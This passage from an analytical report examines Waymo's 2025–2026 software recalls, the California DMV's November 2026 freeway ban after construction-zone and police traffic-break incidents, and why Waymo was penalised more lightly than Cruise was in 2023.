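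| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Temporary limits on where and in what weather the cars drove; permanent fix still in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update, finished on June 29 |

The school bus fault came from a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The software could classify a car waiting behind a bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions.

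The flooding recall followed a single incident on April 20, 2026. An empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and continued at a lower speed. Waymo restricted its cars that day and decided on a recall four days later.

The number of recalls is poor evidence of how dangerous a company is, because a company that recalls its whole fleet after a single flooded road will have more recalls than one that waits for an injury. The school bus and construction zone faults are more worrying because in both cases the software gave too much weight to one goal, such as keeping out of a bus's way, and too little to a more important one. No part failed, so a safety case has to address these faults under safety of the intended function. They are hard to test for because engineers have to think of the conflict between goals first.

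Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that NHTSA and the NTSB were also investigating Waymo's driving software after one of its cars struck a child near a school in January 2026. NHTSA had separately demanded information about robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews.

California's DMV can suspend cars covered by an open recall, but a federal investigation alone is not a ground for suspension. Read literally, this rule could have applied to the flooding recall while Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. The DMV does not appear to have used this power, and it had little reason to if the temporary limits kept the cars away from floods.

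### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its problems with construction zones began in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it detected and responded to closures.

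Despite those improvements, on May 18 seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The software sometimes failed to recognize the work zone and at other times prioritized avoiding a different hazard. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

It isn't clear whether California had any part in the May restriction. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted" its freeway operations. The DMV later referred to "a prior restriction", without saying publicly who had imposed it. Waymo may have agreed to a DMV request, as Cruise did in August 2023. If Waymo acted alone, it could also decide by itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways.

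The June software update was meant to make the cars recognize construction zones better, prioritize them over other freeway hazards, and slow down when they detected a possible zone. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo added ways to identify planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, before every car had the update. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on July 29. Both dates could be right if Waymo spent the first month driving on freeways without public passengers.

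### A wider service in August

While Waymo was dealing with these faults, it was waiting for permission to carry paying passengers across much more of California. The DMV had approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, four days after Waymo finished repairing the school bus fault and before the new mileage requirement existed. Until then, Waymo's permitted area covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in Northern California and was mainly within Los Angeles city limits in Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The new area included San Diego and Sacramento, according to *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), in which Waymo also asked the CPUC to approve a new vehicle called the Ojai.

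The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's request on August 14, 2026, about two weeks after freeway rides resumed. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains why the commission's staff rejected two protests from San Diego's transit system and its taxi committee. The transit system feared that stalled Waymos would block buses and trolleys, and pointed to the San Francisco blackout in December 2025. The staff replied that the DMV was responsible for road safety, and that objections about taxi jobs and local control belonged in the commission's separate work on its rules.

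They had to check whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan was complete. The same division of work had frustrated San Francisco in 2023, and it meant the construction zone recall could not count against the expansion.

Waymo's record may have slowed the decision, though. The CPUC took 42 days to approve Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles in 2024 and 54 days to approve one that included San Jose in 2025. This one took 198 days. In May the staff asked for more information about children riding alone and about passengers' safety when the service breaks down. The blackout probably prompted the question about breakdowns. Waymo answered within two weeks, but approval took another three months, for reasons not given in the disposition. The larger area and the new vehicle may also have added to the work.

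### The incidents of November 5 and 6

On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which California Highway Patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the Waymo tried to pass and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. Video of the encounter spread widely online.

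The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit on November 11. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told reporters that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The public learned of the order on November 17, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The rules for lifting a restriction require data but no minimum number of test miles, so Waymo doesn't have to drive the 25,000 miles required to add a new type of road. It can still test on freeways with a human at the wheel.

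Waymo's past failures clearly counted in this decision. Seven of its cars entered active work zones in May, and Waymo was back on California's freeways by the end of July. In November only three cars entered work zones, but the DMV banned Waymo from freeways within a week. The DMV said the difference was that the problem had returned "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" (Groveman, quoted in Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The Highway Patrol incident probably added to the pressure, since it was a different kind of failure and many people had seen it.

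Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is fair if it means they were rare compared with the distance its cars drive. But cars that share the same software can also share its mistakes. Five cars went wrong in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three near Burlingame on a third. If one Waymo drives into a closed lane, the DMV has reason to worry that others may do the same there, whereas one human driver's mistake is little evidence of what other drivers will do.

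The ban applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway driving everywhere else. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise had also stopped its robotaxis in other states after California suspended its permits. A strict state's order can therefore affect a company's service in states that would not have acted on their own.

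The ban was still in force on November 19, with no timetable for lifting it, and apparently had not changed by early December. Waymo said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service.

### Why Cruise lost its permits and Waymo lost only freeways

The California DMV punished Cruise much more severely in 2023.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath | Three robotaxis entered a construction closure; another tried to pass police holding back traffic |
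| Injuries | Severe | None reported |
| DMV's grounds | Cars unsafe for the public; misrepresented safety information | Imminent hazard on freeways |
| Time from first incident to order | 22 days | 6 days |
| What the company lost | All driverless service and driverless testing | Driverless service and testing on freeways |
| What it kept | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless service on other roads |

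Waymo said it was still providing more than half a million trips a week after the ban. That total covers all its markets, and California accounts for a large part of it. In late 2025, Waymo was already providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, or about 230,000 a week.

The new rules partly explain the difference, because they made it easier for the DMV to ban a company from one type of road. But the DMV also had to decide that a partial ban was enough. It had found an imminent hazard on the freeways, so it could have suspended Waymo's whole permit.

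The type of fault probably influenced that decision. Cruise's software could mistake a frontal collision for a side collision on any street, so closing some roads would not have removed the danger. Waymo's recall described a fault on freeways, which a freeway ban addresses. But the ban does nothing about city streets, where police also direct traffic and San Francisco's officials have complained about Waymo's cars.

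Nobody was hurt near Burlingame, and Waymo's recall report mentions no collision in the 13 earlier cases. Officials may find it hard to justify stopping a whole service when there is no victim, though the DMV's test does not require it to wait for an injury. The lack of injuries is weak evidence about the risk to construction workers. If each of the 16 entries had the same independent chance of causing a crash, 16 entries without a crash would be compatible with a chance of up to about 17 percent per entry. The true figure could be higher, because cars that made the same mistake on the same day are not really independent.

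Candor may also have helped Waymo. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information but has not publicly accused Waymo of this. Waymo's recall reports give the date of each group of incidents and the number of cars involved, including those in which nobody was hurt. Still, outsiders know what Cruise told officials only because a law firm later reviewed its messages, and nobody has published a similar review of Waymo. Waymo also had less opportunity to hide the November incidents, because one happened in an active work zone and the other was on video.

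Cruise claimed about five million driverless miles before its crash, whereas Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. On city streets, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is a good reason for the DMV to let it keep operating there. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it does not support leaving Waymo on them. The ban therefore matches the evidence well, but this may be a coincidence, because the DMV did not mention Waymo's crash rate when it explained the order.

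The explanation least flattering to the DMV is that Waymo has become too large to stop. Pollman and Barry's phrase "too big to ban" fits Waymo in 2026 much better than it fitted Uber's handful of self-driving Volvos in 2016. Many thousands of Californians would have noticed a full suspension. The Assembly analysis calls Waymo the only autonomous vehicle company with a deployment permit, though it also says there may be two such companies. Fully suspending Waymo could therefore have ended most of the state's paid driverless service.

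Waymo's size did not protect its freeway service, however. The DMV barred the country's largest robotaxi operator from every freeway in the state within a week of incidents that injured nobody. It took longer to suspend Cruise, a much smaller company, after a severe injury. Waymo's size could have helped only by making a full suspension less likely, and there is no public evidence that the DMV considered one.

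Cruise's own history is a better test of these explanations than a comparison between the two companies. After the fire engine collision, which caused only minor injuries, the DMV let Cruise keep carrying passengers with a smaller fleet, even though its record was already poor and it was not too large to stop. Two months later, after the dragging and Cruise's incomplete account of it, the DMV suspended its driverless permits. The differences were the more severe injury and the DMV's lower trust in the company. Cruise was not much smaller by then, and the DMV had gained no new powers.

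The strongest explanations for Waymo's lighter penalty are therefore injury, candor, and a fault that the DMV could isolate by banning Waymo from freeways. We can't separate the effects of injury and candor, because both changed for Cruise in the same crash. A clearer test would be a case in which a company's car seriously injured someone on a city street and the company told the DMV everything the same day.
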